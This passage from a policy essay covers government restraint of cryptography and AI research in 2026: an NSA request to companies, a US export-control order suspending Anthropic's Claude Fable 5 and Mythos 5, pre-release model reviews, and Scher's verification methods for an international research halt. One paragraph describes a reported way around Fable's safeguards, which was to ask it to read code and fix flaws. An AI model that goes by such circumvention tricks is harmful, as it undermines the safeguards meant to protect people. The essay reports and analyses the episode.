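The NSA's 1981 plan to restrain research was public, applied to finished papers and gave authors someone to appeal to. In 2026 its discussions stayed secret for months, and it reportedly asked for the research itself to stop. It was also approaching a few large companies instead of academics. Academics build their careers on publishing and could refuse the NSA without much risk. The companies lose little by withholding a mathematical result, but they need the government's goodwill, as Anthropic had learned in June,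 so it is harder for them than for academics to treat a request as voluntary.

### Disclosing carefully without slowing research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers who find a threat to systems in use should disclose it responsibly, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but it opposes restraint in the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Stopping friendly researchers from trying does not remove any weakness in the cipher, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

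The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on her role there, and the events support it. Two companies had separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third group could presumably do the same.

The intelligence officials' fear of theft is the best answer to her. A foreign agency that can't make a discovery itself may still be able to steal it, but only if someone else has made it. A pause is therefore most useful when foreign agencies are more able to steal the research than to do the mathematics themselves, and when defenders need only a short time to finish their repairs. Here the repairs will take at least months. Defenders can also learn from continued secret research which systems to replace first, so a laboratory that can guard its results does more good by continuing.

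The companies cited Goldwasser in their joint statement to explain why they kept testing their models. But her case for research rests partly on open inquiry and independent peer review, and the companies' findings had neither. Cryptographers outside the companies and the government could not check whether the weaknesses were as limited as the companies claimed. Showing the work to a few independent cryptographers under a secrecy agreement would address much of this objection without revealing anything to attackers.

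### The order to withdraw Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order was based on export control law, which restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad.

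Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to know their users' nationalities.

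The order did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the trick was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. A demonstration had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could find them without any trick. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, none could release a new model.

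Anthropic argued from marginal risk, and if its account is accurate, the order did little for security. But that account comes from the company that was losing business, and the government did not publish its own. Anthropic had also set no public standard for Fable's safeguards, so outsiders could not judge whether the officials had overreacted or the company had launched too early.

In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick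 could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The reported terms do not set a test that a model must pass or name anyone Anthropic could appeal to.

The interruption lasted almost three weeks. It showed that governments, like companies, can use structured access to withhold a model. Officials stopped hundreds of millions of people from using one within hours. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, while people using open-weight models could continue, whatever their purpose. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

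The government had begun to intervene before release as well. In June it asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that officials had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The same month, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

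In practice, the reviews appear to go further. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how the government handled the cryptography findings. The NSA has the strongest claim to technical competence because few other agencies could test a model's hacking or code-breaking skills.

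The agency is also a customer. Defense One (2026) reported that its red teams, which test security by staging attacks, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing until they lost access in June, and that by August the agency was pushing to adopt AI faster. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills itself may want to keep them from others for reasons that have little to do with public safety, much as it did with differential cryptanalysis.

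Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company would prefer that to an unexplained order on a Friday evening, and the public has reason to prefer it too. If officials publish their criteria, people can tell whether a model was blocked because it failed a test or because its maker fell out of favour, and whether the criteria are too lax.

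### Official review before publication

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the institute that stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, has considered a much stricter system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Scher thinks limiting computer chips would not be enough, because better algorithms could keep AI advancing on existing chips. Countries would therefore have to restrict research as well, and each would want to know that the others were complying.

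Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with the agreement, including official review before publication. This review would apply to controlled research, which is allowed under the agreement but monitored, at organisations that had declared themselves likely to do dangerous work. OpenAI and Anthropic would be obvious candidates. The review would be mandatory, unlike the NSA's scheme of 1981, and the inspectors would work for an international authority. Scher does not try to decide which research to ban, and he acknowledges that some of the 28 methods are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable.

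A reviewer of papers sees only what people want to publish. A secret government project would submit nothing, and the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. Scher therefore combines paper review with checks on the research itself. Organisations would register their plans in advance, AI systems would search their code for forbidden work, and full-time auditors would work on site, as government inspectors have at US nuclear power plants since 1978. Whistleblowers, with legal protection and perhaps a financial reward, would help expose secret projects.

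Small projects would be the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to detect every group of chips that small. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding projects at a later stage, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes far more computing. The number of people who can advance the field is also manageable, probably in the tens of thousands, although AI systems that do research could soon make that count less useful.

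These powers would be far greater than anything the NSA asked of cryptographers, and they make sense only if the danger is as great as Scher believes. Fake news or software flaws could not justify putting government inspectors in laboratories. Registering plans in advance is easier to defend on its own, since reviewers could object before the work was finished, a chance the board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 did not have.
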